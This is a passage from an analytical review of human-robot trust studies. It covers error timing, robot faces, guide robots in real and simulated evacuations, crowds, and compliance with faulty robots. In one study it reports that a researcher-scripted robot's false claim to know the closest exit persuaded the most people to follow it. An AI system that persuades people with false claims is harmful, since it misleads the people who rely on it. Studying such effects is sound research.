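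The robot made serious errors on the first day for three participants and on the last day for the other three. It asked for personal information and then revealed it to a visitor. An experimenter also rushed into the kitchen and announced that the robot had left the gas on. After the tasks on the final visit, a siren sounded, a red light came on and the robot announced a fire in the garage.

The people who had seen the errors that same day were willing to involve the robot. Two left the fire to it and one chose to fight the fire with it. Nobody who had seen the errors on the first day wanted its help. One of them did not trust the robot, and two trusted neither the robot nor themselves.

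A primacy effect would produce this pattern. The result is striking because the people who trusted the robot had seen its errors recently, while the others had seen them earlier and then had five visits without a serious error. But the study had only six people, and even if the timing of the errors made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three people willing to involve the robot would all be in the same group.

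Rossi and colleagues had another reason to expect late errors to do less damage. They thought people who had already bonded with the robot would forgive it more easily, as people in long relationships seem to forgive each other. This explanation and a primacy effect predict the same choices in their experiment. To distinguish them, a researcher could make the robot good company during the early visits without letting it show any competence. A bond would then still protect the robot from later errors, even though people had no early evidence that it was reliable.

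These errors also differed in kind from miscounting toothpicks. One participant complained that the robot had promised not to tell their secret. Law and Scheutz distinguish performance-based trust, in a robot's competence and reliability, from relation-based trust, in its sincerity and ethics. A robot that betrays a secret on the first day may permanently lose relation-based trust, whatever people think of its competence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect of an early factual error would have lasted as long.

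The fire is also an imperfect test because nothing the robot had done in the house showed whether it could put out a fire. Law and Scheutz describe experiments by Shu and colleagues and by Soh and colleagues in which people's trust carried over more readily to tasks that resembled the ones they had watched. In the Hertfordshire house, participants would not trust the robot in life-threatening situations, but they said they would trust it to remind them to take medicines. People who rejected its help with the fire might therefore still have accepted its medicine reminders.

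Politeness could also have affected the answers, because the robot itself asked participants what to do about the fire. When it asked them whether it had made any errors, they said it had not, but they later rated those errors as severe. Rossi and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to criticise the robot in its presence.

### When errors follow a good start

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes experiments with robots that helped people to bathe in bed and to eat. The researchers measured participants' trust after several successful trials, then had the robots start making errors. In the bathing task, younger adults' trust fell at first but returned to its earlier level even though the errors continued.

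If people simply counted the robot's successes and failures, their trust would not be expected to recover this way. As the errors continued, their estimate of its reliability should fall to its actual reliability and stay there. The younger adults may have learned from several harmless mistakes with a washcloth that another one was not worth worrying about. In terms of the previous section, the loss they expected from an error would have fallen while its probability stayed the same. Because everyone began with successful trials, the experiment cannot show whether errors at the very beginning would have had a longer effect.

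Manor and colleagues found no lasting benefit from a robot's correct first answers. Their robot looked like a desk lamp and sat beside students as they solved twelve visual puzzles, picking the missing shape in a pattern. The robot pressed one of four buttons to answer, and the screen then showed whether the student and the robot had each been right. For ten students, the robot was always right. For another ten, it was right on the first three puzzles and the seventh, and wrong on the other eight. For the last ten, it scanned the puzzles but gave no answers.

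The researchers then asked the students whether they would trust the robot's solution to a difficult task. Seven out of ten would trust the robot that had always been right, two out of ten would trust the one that had given no answers, and only one out of ten would trust the one that had started well and then failed. Someone who initially thought every accuracy rate equally likely would have expected this last robot to be right 80% of the time after three puzzles but only 36% of the time by the end, so ordinary learning is enough to explain why so few trusted it. Its first three answers were also weaker evidence of its ability than they might seem, because the researchers had put the simplest puzzles first, and a robot that solves easy puzzles may not be able to solve hard ones.

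Manor and colleagues included the early successes so that students would not conclude that the robot was malfunctioning, a sensible precaution with people who believe that a robot is either working or broken. They cite work by Desai and colleagues showing that consistent performance has a large effect on trust, even when it is imperfect. A robot that starts well and then fails could therefore lose trust both because it makes errors and because it is inconsistent.

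No two groups in either experiment saw the same errors in a different order, so neither experiment can confirm or rule out a primacy effect. But Manor and colleagues' result shows that a few correct answers at the start will not keep people relying on a robot that is wrong most of the time afterwards.

### Which impressions last

First impressions might also persist from one meeting to the next. In *The persistence of first impressions* (Paetzel, Perugia and Castellano, 2020), 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their impression of the robot's competence settled first, while their sense of it as a threat fluctuated most. Competence is probably the most important of these impressions for someone deciding whether to take advice. People's opinion of a robot adviser's ability may therefore be easy to change for only a short time.

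An impression of a robot can settle quickly and still change with new evidence. If the robot keeps playing equally well, an ordinary learner's estimate of its ability will settle because each answer adds less to what they already know. To test whether early impressions of competence resist change, an experimenter would need to make the robot noticeably better or worse in a later session and measure how quickly people revised their estimates. The experiment would also need a comparison group that had seen the same answers in a different order.

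Paetzel and colleagues compared robots that looked more and less human, and found evidence that differences in how people perceived them persisted across the sessions. These impressions depended at least partly on how the robots looked, unlike the impression that Xu and Howard studied, which came from whether an answer was correct.

### Impressions from a robot's face

People can form an opinion of a robot before it has given any advice. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, studied this with Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a translucent mask. They created eight faces by varying the size and shape of the eyes and the thickness of the eyebrows, because they expected babyish features to inspire trust. Each of the 32 participants rated all eight faces on five statements, including one about whether they could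 trust the robot.

Participants also played a Trust Game, in which a player can give tokens to a partner. The tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to return, so giving more tokens means accepting more risk. Participants had to base their decisions on the robots' faces alone. Barrow and Moore never revealed how the robots responded, so that one robot's behaviour would not affect how much people gave to the next.

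Participants rated their trust in faces with round eyes at about 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 for faces with narrow eyes, and their investments in the game supported the same conclusion. Larger eyes did not increase trust, although Barrow and Moore had expected them to, and some participants found them "alien in appearance". The faces appeared only a few seconds apart, which may have encouraged people to compare them. Someone who meets a single robot might pay less attention to the shape of its eyes.

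A person might begin with a higher opinion of a robot because of its face, even though its eyes have no bearing on whether it can count toothpicks. That first opinion should gradually matter less as the person sees how the robot performs. Suppose one face leads a person to start with the belief Beta(3, 2) about a robot's reliability, and another face leads them to start with Beta(2, 3). The expected reliability of the two robots is then 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. If both robots give the same twenty answers and the person learns whether each was correct, the gap should shrink to four points.

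A robot's appearance can affect whether people take its advice. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues in which people made a drink for an alien while a robot advised them on the ingredients. Participants trusted the robot more, and followed its advice more, when its face had features that psychologists associate with trustworthiness. Since they could hardly know what an alien likes to drink, the robot's face may have had more influence than it would on a task where people can see whether the advice is right.

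## Following a guide robot in an emergency after it has failed

People fleeing a fire have much more to lose from bad advice than people counting toothpicks, so they might give up sooner on a faulty robot. During the 2010s, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tested this with robots that guide people out of buildings. In simulated evacuations, many people stopped using a robot after it had guided them badly. But in a real building with smoke and alarms, almost everyone followed the robot, including people who had just seen it get lost.

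### Guides through a virtual maze

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, describe two online experiments in which people had to find the exit of a maze that looked like an office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. The good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. One faulty robot wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, and another went to a corner with no exit and stopped. Each robot performed the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know this when they made their second choice.

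The researchers had trouble finding failures that people would recognise. In pilot studies, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not realise that a robot had failed when it kept driving into a wall.

The first experiment had 106 participants. Each round offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. In the first round, 85% chose to use the robot. Robinette and colleagues compared 30 people who had used a good robot with 60 who had used a faulty one. After bad guidance, self-reported trust fell by 53%, but use of the robot fell by only 30 percentage points. After good guidance, trust fell by 4% and use by 17 percentage points. The difference in use between the two groups could have been due to chance.

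Participants' comments help explain why people's use of a robot did not always match their trust in it. Three of the five people who gave up the good robot had no complaint about it and wanted to try the maze by themselves. Of the 42 people who used a faulty robot again, 20 did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason, so some people who rely on a faulty robot may just want to see what it does next.

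In the second experiment, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. Fewer people (70%) chose the robot in the first round, and many explained that they were unwilling to let their survival depend on a machine. After bad guidance, use of the robot fell by 50 points and self-reported trust again fell by 53%. After good guidance, use of the robot fell by only 3 points. People's choices in the second round correlated more closely with their stated trust (0.75) than in the bonus experiment (0.42).

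The odds do not explain this difference. Before the bonus experiment, participants read that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents without a robot. Someone who cared only about the money should have chosen the robot if they thought it had more than a 50% chance of guiding them well. The threshold was also 50% in the survival experiment, where participants read that people typically survived with a good guide, typically did not with a bad one, and survived about half the time without one. After one failure, someone who began with a flat belief about the robot would expect good guidance only 33% of the time and should go alone, while someone who began with the confident belief described earlier would still expect it 73% of the time and should keep the robot.

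The difference probably came from how much people cared about the result. Only about half of the participants in the bonus experiment ranked money as their main motivation, and the rest chose saving time or having fun. In the survival experiment, one participant wrote, "Burning building, needed to get out." People apparently took an imaginary death more seriously than losing a real dollar. However, Robinette and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and added arms and a sign to the emergency robot, so motivation may not be the only cause.

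Neither experiment used disagreement trials, because participants chose whether to have a guide before they or the robot had proposed a route. Wagner and colleagues describe a later simulation that was closer to a real evacuation. A robot led people to a meeting room in a virtual office, sometimes by a long detour. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to guide them out. People who had seen the detour were much less likely to follow the robot or say they trusted it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015) also used a simulated office evacuation, to study when a robot should apologise.

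### Smoke in a real building

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, repeated the experiment with a physical robot. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the study's real purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each of them to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

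Each volunteer then read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. It was directing them away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. If each of those 13 had been only 50% likely to follow, as in the survival maze, the chance of all of them doing so would have been about 1 in 8,000, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the difference from the maze. But because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment could not measure how much the earlier failure mattered. It may have reduced people's trust, but not enough to change what they did.

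Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory versions of the experiment. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner lists three, in which the robot was broken, was immobilised, or gave incorrect guidance. An experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture in the way, and Gizmodo reported that two of them squeezed past the furniture.

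In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave totals for all 42 volunteers. Of these, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Robinette, Li and colleagues also noted that most of the people directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. Only one breakdown fits all these reports:

| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
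|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided well beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down or was immobilised | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In a later summary of the results, Wagner and colleagues wrote that all 13 people who had seen no failure followed the robot, and that 27 of the 29 who had seen a failure (93%) "followed or stood by" it. These 29 are the 13 people who saw the robot get lost and the 16 in the exploratory versions. Robinette's totals give 26 (90%) instead of 27.

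Combining the groups also hides a difference between them. When the robot had failed earlier but pointed to a real exit, 22 of 23 people followed it, compared with only two of six when it pointed to the dark room. The second group is small, but the difference suggests that people responded much more to an error they could see while deciding than to one from a few minutes earlier.

### Why the risk framework predicted refusal

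Wagner and colleagues had expected people to stop following the robot after it failed. An evacuation seems to meet the first three of their conditions for trust, illustrated earlier by the trust fall. People who follow a guide robot depend on where it leads, which they could avoid by leaving through a familiar exit. At best, the robot leads them quickly to safety, and at worst, it leads them into danger. But the fourth condition is that people think the robot is likely enough to help them well, and its failure should make them doubt that.

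The framework calculates risk as loss multiplied by probability, which leads to the same prediction. Suppose someone rates being led astray as a loss of 100 points and will accept a risk of up to 20. If they think there is a 10% chance that the robot will lead them astray, the risk is 10 and they follow it. If watching it go in circles raises their estimate to 40%, the risk is 40 and they should leave the way they came in. The greater the possible loss, the smaller the chance of error they can accept, so danger should make people less forgiving of a robot's mistakes. That prediction fits the results of the survival maze but not those of the real building.

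However, the framework's calculation treats refusing to trust the robot as free of risk, even though in the experiment smoke had filled the corridor through which people had entered. Suppose a person thought there was a 60% chance that the fire had blocked that route and a 40% chance that the robot was wrong. If both errors were equally harmful, they should follow the robot despite its poor record. Gizmodo similarly suggested that people might have assumed the robot was programmed to send them to the best exit, perhaps because the fire was near the other one.

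The 26 people in the main experiment may therefore have made a reasonable choice. The two who squeezed past the furniture are better evidence of overtrust, because they could see that the robot was pointing to a dark room rather than an exit.

Smoke is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also followed a robot in later evacuations that had an alarm but no smoke. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a robot led people to a cubicle to read a paper. Four minutes later, an experimenter triggered the smoke alarms, and the robot directed people to a more distant exit that they had not used before. Signs marked both this exit and the familiar one. The robot had made no earlier mistake, and 12 of 14 people followed it. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and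 colleagues, 2023) covers a wider set of conditions with 112 people, 95% of whom followed the robot's guidance.

### Why people may have followed the robot

Wagner and colleagues considered several explanations for their failed prediction, including that people thought a robot could get lost on the way to a conference room and still know where the exit was. The researchers observe that most participants noticed the mistake and followed the robot anyway, but people can notice a mistake without thinking it relevant. A stronger objection is that people in the virtual office became much less likely to follow the robot after it took a detour to a meeting room before the emergency. If people thought the detour was relevant on a screen, it is hard to see why they would dismiss it in a real building.

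Participants may also have felt that they had little to lose, in which case following even an unreliable robot would have seemed to carry almost no risk. Some explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. According to Wagner's slides, participants rated the emergency low on realism.

But those who found the emergency realistic also followed the robot. People sitting at their own computers were in no danger either, and many of them abandoned a faulty robot. They had a clear goal, though, which was to reach safety before a countdown ended. The volunteers in the building had no countdown, so some may have seen little reason to think carefully about which way to go.

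Stress could instead have made people too passive to question the robot. Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that people in emergencies become willing to accept most instructions, and they suggest that adrenaline may narrow attention to the most obvious route, which in this building was the one the robot was pointing to. Stress would explain why a real alarm led to more following than a simulated one. However, this explanation is hard to combine with the previous one, because a person who feels no danger has little reason to be severely stressed. Each explanation could still be true of different participants.

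Many participants did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. They had come in through the marked doorway, but may not have thought of it when the alarm sounded. Wagner and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't realise they have a choice may not meet the conditions for trust. This situation also differs from a disagreement trial, because the person has no answer of their own for the robot to contradict.

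This explanation fits the contrast with the simulations best. People in the maze were shown a question about whether they wanted a guide, and the robot in the virtual office asked people the same thing, which reminded them that they could refuse. The robot in the building only pointed. An experimenter could test the explanation by asking people in the building whether they wanted to follow the robot or leave the way they had come in. If people who had seen the robot get lost then became less likely to follow it, much of the original result was probably due to people overlooking the alternative.

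According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers also suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Its physical presence may have contributed, since a robot may have less influence on a screen than in person. In a study by Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room instructed them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video.

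When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from what they had just done. Many of them may not have noticed that they had an alternative, so it is doubtful that they weighed the robot's trustworthiness. To measure trust separately from the choice to follow it, an experimenter would have to ask about trust after the robot had led people to the conference room but before the alarm. If people who had seen the robot get lost gave it a low trust rating and then followed it, they would have relied on it without trusting it.

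### When a crowd goes the other way

If people follow a faulty robot because they don't think of an alternative, a crowd running in another direction should draw them away from it. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested this with 480 participants in a virtual office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or with a pointless figure of eight on the way. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to get out. For half of them, animated people ran to the left while the robot directed participants to the right. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

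The researchers also compared two ways of guiding people. In "shepherding", one robot accompanied the person to the exit. In "handoff", stationary robots stood at junctions, each pointing to the next robot or the exit. The table shows the percentage of people who followed the robot's guidance.

| Method and earlier performance | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, no mistake | 75% | 45% |
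| Shepherding, mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Handoff, no mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Handoff, mistake | 19% | 3% |

Fewer people followed the robot's guidance in every version with a crowd. After the shepherding robot made a mistake, 78% followed the crowd instead. The mistake seemed to matter more when a crowd was present. The share who followed this robot fell from 45% to 12% with a crowd and from 75% to 60% without one, though the second drop could be due to chance, with about 60 people in each group. People may therefore be more likely to act on their doubts about a robot when they can see another way out.

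Following the crowd can be reasonable, because other people may know the building or have seen the fire. But a large crowd is weaker evidence than it appears if most people in it are only following each other. Following the crowd can also be dangerous when everyone heads for the same door. In his slides, Wagner gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. Nayyar and Wagner note that guiding even part of a crowd to a different exit can make bottlenecks less likely and less deadly. Ignoring a reliable robot could therefore lead to more deaths.

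A short explanation persuaded many people to leave the crowd. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used the same simulation with a shepherding robot that had already made a mistake. They randomly assigned 240 people to see one of four messages. A simple request to follow the robot persuaded 22% of people, or 25% with "because I am a robot" added. Calling it an emergency robot persuaded 32%, and claiming that it knew the closest exit persuaded 44%. Only this last message did significantly better than the simple request. In a second experiment, a longer explanation added about seven seconds to the evacuation without persuading more people.

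The most persuasive message was false, because the two exits were equally far away. Many people accepted the claim from a robot that had just led them in a figure of eight. An explanation can therefore make people more likely to follow a robot without making the robot more reliable.

It is not clear whether a crowd would have as much influence in a real building. In the simulation without a crowd, only 27% of people followed the handoff robots, even when the robots had made no mistake. In the later physical evacuations, which used both single robots and teams, 95% of people overall followed the robots' guidance. The simulation therefore greatly underestimated how readily people would follow a robot. Wagner (2021) argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers should check simulated evacuations against real-world experiments because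 people behave differently when they feel threatened.

The animated crowd also ran straight to an exit. Nayyar and Wagner acknowledge in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) that a real crowd is unlikely to do this, because most emergencies begin with confusion and a search for information. They planned physical evacuations in which people working with the experimenters would ignore the robot's directions. These could show whether people will leave a physical robot when they see others do so.

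## Compliance with robots that people rate as unreliable

Researchers often cite the evacuation of the smoke-filled building as evidence that people overtrust robots. The argument has three premises:

- People follow a robot that they have seen fail.
- People who follow a robot trust it.
- The robot's reliability and the stakes do not justify that trust.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same people in the same situation. In the evacuation, people followed a robot they had seen fail, but many may not have noticed another way out, so it is doubtful that they trusted it. Experiments in calmer conditions make it easier to test each premise.

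### Following a robot after seeing it fail

Visitors to a friend's house can ignore the friend's robot much more easily than people in a burning building can ignore a robot guide. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) studied such visitors in the University of Hertfordshire's research house. Each of 40 participants came for an imaginary lunch with a friend, found the friend was out, and dealt with the friend's robot instead (procedure described in Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*). For some, the robot carried out their selections correctly and moved smoothly. For others, it got a selection wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

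The robot then made four odd requests. It asked visitors to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. Visitors rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy than the working one, but they obeyed it about as often. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. No whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage, so it probably means that they complied with 143 of the 160 requests.

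When almost everyone complies, a small experiment can miss a real difference. Suppose each group had 20 people, and 18 of those with the working robot carried out a request. Compliance with the faulty robot would have had to fall to 11 people for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The experiment did find that compliance depended on whether people could undo the effects of a request, as they could after putting letters in a bin but not after pouring orange juice into a plant pot. Visitors were therefore paying some attention to the consequences, even if the robot's mistakes made little difference to what they did.

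Errors do not always reduce people's ratings by much. *On the impact of different types of errors on trust* (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with 160 people in total. In the first, a robot told 100 people how to build a toy car. It made no mistakes with 34 of them. With the rest, it either knocked parts off the table or gave a wrong first instruction that made the last step impossible.

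People who had seen the robot make an error reported less trust in it than people who had not (p = 0.03). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen no error would have the higher trust rating about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But people who had seen an error were not significantly less willing to work with the robot in a factory, an office or their home, or to let it care for a relative. If the answers to these five questions were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least one difference as large as the one in trust about 14% of the time. Neither the type of error nor whether the robot acknowledged it made a significant difference.

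In the second study, Flook and colleagues measured how close 60 people would stand to a humanoid robot. The robot had either knocked over a pile of objects, mistaken the experimenter's gender or made no error. The researchers had not expected people who saw it knock things over to walk closer to it than people who saw no error, but they did. The same people stopped the robot sooner when it approached them. Perhaps they felt safe near a clumsy robot as long as they controlled the distance. Neither study measured whether people took advice they could have refused, so the results show only that errors had a weak effect on what people said and where they stood.

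Ratings can also recover while errors continue, as they did for the bathing robot in *Do Mistakes Matter?*. The same ten younger adults tried a robot that fed them with a spoon, and their ratings of it fell and stayed low. In its worst error, it caught the spoon on a bowl and flung food at the person, so people may have seen its errors as more severe than the bathing robot's. Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, tried only the feeding robot, and their ratings did not change significantly. But only four of them reported noticing any errors, so the others may have seen no reason to lower their ratings.

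These ratings poorly predicted whether people wanted the robots. Only three of nine younger adults said they might buy the bathing robot for an older relative, although their ratings of it had recovered. Of all 19 participants, 16 would consider buying the feeding robot. Participants could not control either robot, so the experiment does not show whether they would have chosen to rely on them.

*Who Should I Believe?* comes closer to testing disagreement, because its healthcare robot contradicted participants' own memories. Many participants suspected that the robot had malfunctioned or that someone had interfered with it, but they were still likely to follow its recommendation.

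In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. Repeated and varied failures may affect trust similarly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that trust ratings fell after a robot's first failure. By the third, ratings did not depend significantly on whether the robot had repeated one mistake or made different ones.

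### When an attentive robot gets things wrong

A robot's manner can affect how much its mistakes reduce people's reliance on it. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, asked 80 students to work with a robot dog to find cubes in an outdoor area. The cubes had symbols that would help the students decipher a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or failed on all but one of its turns. The dog was also either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they did not. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

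Each student then solved nine visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the dog recommended one of four answers by standing next to it. It was wrong on five of the last six puzzles. The researchers had warned the students that the dog was still learning, but never told them which answers were correct.

Students whose dog had searched badly gave the same wrong answers as the dog more often if it had been attentive (p = 0.05). Those with the attentive dog did so about as often as students whose dog had searched well. The pattern was clearer in trust ratings. In interviews, 68% of students with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose dog was both incompetent and inattentive. One student excused the dog's mistakes by saying, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time."

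Students who discounted the inattentive dog's advice had some reason to, although failing to find cubes is weak evidence of how well it solves puzzles, and dancing is even weaker evidence. The attentive dog therefore seems to have gained influence that its performance did not justify.

Students saw the dog's recommendation before giving any answer of their own, so these were not disagreement trials. A student guessing at random among four answers would match a wrong recommendation a quarter of the time without following it. The comparison between groups is still useful, but the experiment cannot show how often students gave up an answer they would otherwise have chosen.

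### Reasons to follow a robot other than trust

Gaudiello and colleagues argue that when people give up their own answer for a machine's, they show that they trust its knowledge more than their own. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* also links compliance closely to trust, as long as the person could refuse. Treating compliance as a sign of trust is plausible when people have an answer of their own, want to be right and have no other reason to switch.

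Following a robot shows only that a person's trust meets some minimum, which depends on the stakes. If wrongly overriding the robot would be nine times as bad as wrongly following it, following suggests only that the person thinks the robot has more than a 10% chance of being right. If wrongly following it would have no bad consequences for them, their choice shows almost nothing about trust. The visitors who poured orange juice into an imaginary friend's plant probably had almost nothing to lose by following the robot.

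Ratings and behaviour are only loosely related. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 between people's trust in an automated adviser and their compliance with it, so differences in rated trust accounted for about 20% (0.45²) of the variation in compliance. Some of the rest may reflect imprecise measurement, but other motives could still explain much of it.

**Obedience to the experimenter.** Salem and colleagues asked their visitors why they had followed the robot's requests. Twenty-six of the 40 gave answers the researchers classed as "autopilot", such as saying they had simply followed instructions. Eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally behave this way, and six expressed regret. A few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they may have trusted the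 researcher not to let them do any real damage.

Robots may also have some authority of their own. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, most participants kept practising a task at a robot coach's request after saying they wanted to stop, though a human coach persuaded more. Military cadets were no more compliant than civilians, so a habit of following orders does not seem to explain the robot's influence.

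People may be less obedient when they have not signed up for an experiment. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes a student project by Serena Booth, in which a robot asked people to let it into a university residence. Lone individuals did so in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. The requests differed from those in the Hertfordshire house, but the low figure for individuals suggests that people can seem more compliant in a laboratory than they usually are.

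**Politeness.** *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which players could begin by taking a visible brick of the highest possible value. When a robot pointed to a brick they could not see, about 30% took that one instead. Trust alone gave them no reason to switch, because even a player who trusted the robot completely could not have expected a better brick. The study suggests kindness towards the robot as one explanation.

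Other experiments involve no advice. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), the researchers told participants that the experiment was over, and then a robot brought in a tablet inviting them to fill in a 300-question form. People may have agreed out of politeness or boredom, but not because they trusted a recommendation.

Several people who used a faulty guide again in the simulated maze said they did so out of curiosity. Some of Salem and colleagues' visitors said in interviews that they would have done anything the robot asked because the experience was so new. This motive should weaken as people get used to robots, so it is a poor basis for predicting how they will treat a robot they own.

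**Conformity.** People may also change an answer because everyone else disagrees with it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length. They were right 99% of the time when alone, but they repeated a wrong answer 37% of the time when a group of actors had all given it. Researchers who tried the test with groups of robots found no such effect in adults. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) also found no effect in adults, but found that children aged seven to nine conformed.

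Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that adults had resisted because the robots were obviously wrong. They asked 30 people to play a game with three small robots, choosing which of six drawings best matched a word. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible drawing, which differed from the participant's first choice. The 15 participants who saw the robots' choices before finalising their own switched to the robots' answer 29% of the time. The other 15, who did not see those choices, made the same switch 6% of the time.

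Most of this conformity seems to have involved trust in the robots' judgement. When the researchers asked why they had switched, 69% of the participants who had seen the robots' choices said that the robots were smart or that a group was more likely to be right. None mentioned peer pressure, and nobody switched in a round where the best drawing was clear. However, people who reported more pressure on a rating scale also switched more often. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a follow-up study of 63 people by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, found that robots can influence people both by seeming right and by exerting pressure.

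The card game also counts against the claim that people keep following robots they have seen fail. After each round, players learned which drawing was correct. Those who had switched to the robots' answer and been right followed the robots in 55% of the next rounds of this type, compared with 29% for those who had switched and been wrong. Of the players whom the robots misled, 56% never followed them again. The robots were right in three of the six rounds, so players who sometimes followed them did not necessarily trust them too much.

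### Asking people why they complied

After the evacuation in the smoke-filled building, the researchers asked people whether following the robot meant they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that this question may have encouraged people to say yes. In three studies, they asked 146 people about robots the participants had never met, and avoided suggesting trust as an explanation.

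The studies used three situations. In one, a fire alarm sounds and a robot asks the person to follow it to the assembly point. In another, a robot asks for the person's driving licence or other identification. In the third, a robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable. Some participants watched videos of a small wheeled robot and a larger, partly humanoid one, while others answered questions online. The table shows how many said they would comply.

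| Request | Small robot, video | Larger robot, video | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% | 94% |
| Hand over identification | 38% | 25% | 26% |
| Unplug the cable | 88% | 66% | 32% |

During the fire alarm, many people felt they had no alternative to following the robot. One did not know where else to go and wrote, "my only option is to follow." Another preferred to take a chance on the robot rather than risk being in a fire. Staying seemed so dangerous that this person could decide to follow the robot while trusting it very little.

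Unplugging a cable involved a clear choice but little apparent risk. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that only the request for identification combined a real choice with a substantial risk, so it was the best test of trust. Most people refused that request, so compliance was highest in the situations where it was the weakest evidence of trust.

Some participants did mention trust without prompting, and others invented a reassuring explanation, for example that the robot must be checking visitors for security. People can also misreport their motives, especially when imagining what they would do. The cable results varied so much between studies that the percentages probably depend heavily on how the researchers presented the request. None of the robots had failed, and the researchers did not use a trust questionnaire. Their studies show that compliance can have causes other than trust, but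 not how often those causes explain compliance with a robot that people already consider unreliable.

### When following a robot makes people less accurate

Accepting wrong advice does not by itself show overtrust. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people used a threat-detection aid that was right 87% of the time, and agreed with it on 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. Someone who is less accurate than the aid and can't tell when it is wrong should accept all its answers, including the wrong ones. A better test of overtrust would use advice so poor that people would do better to ignore it.

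*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone warfare run with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for less than a second each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

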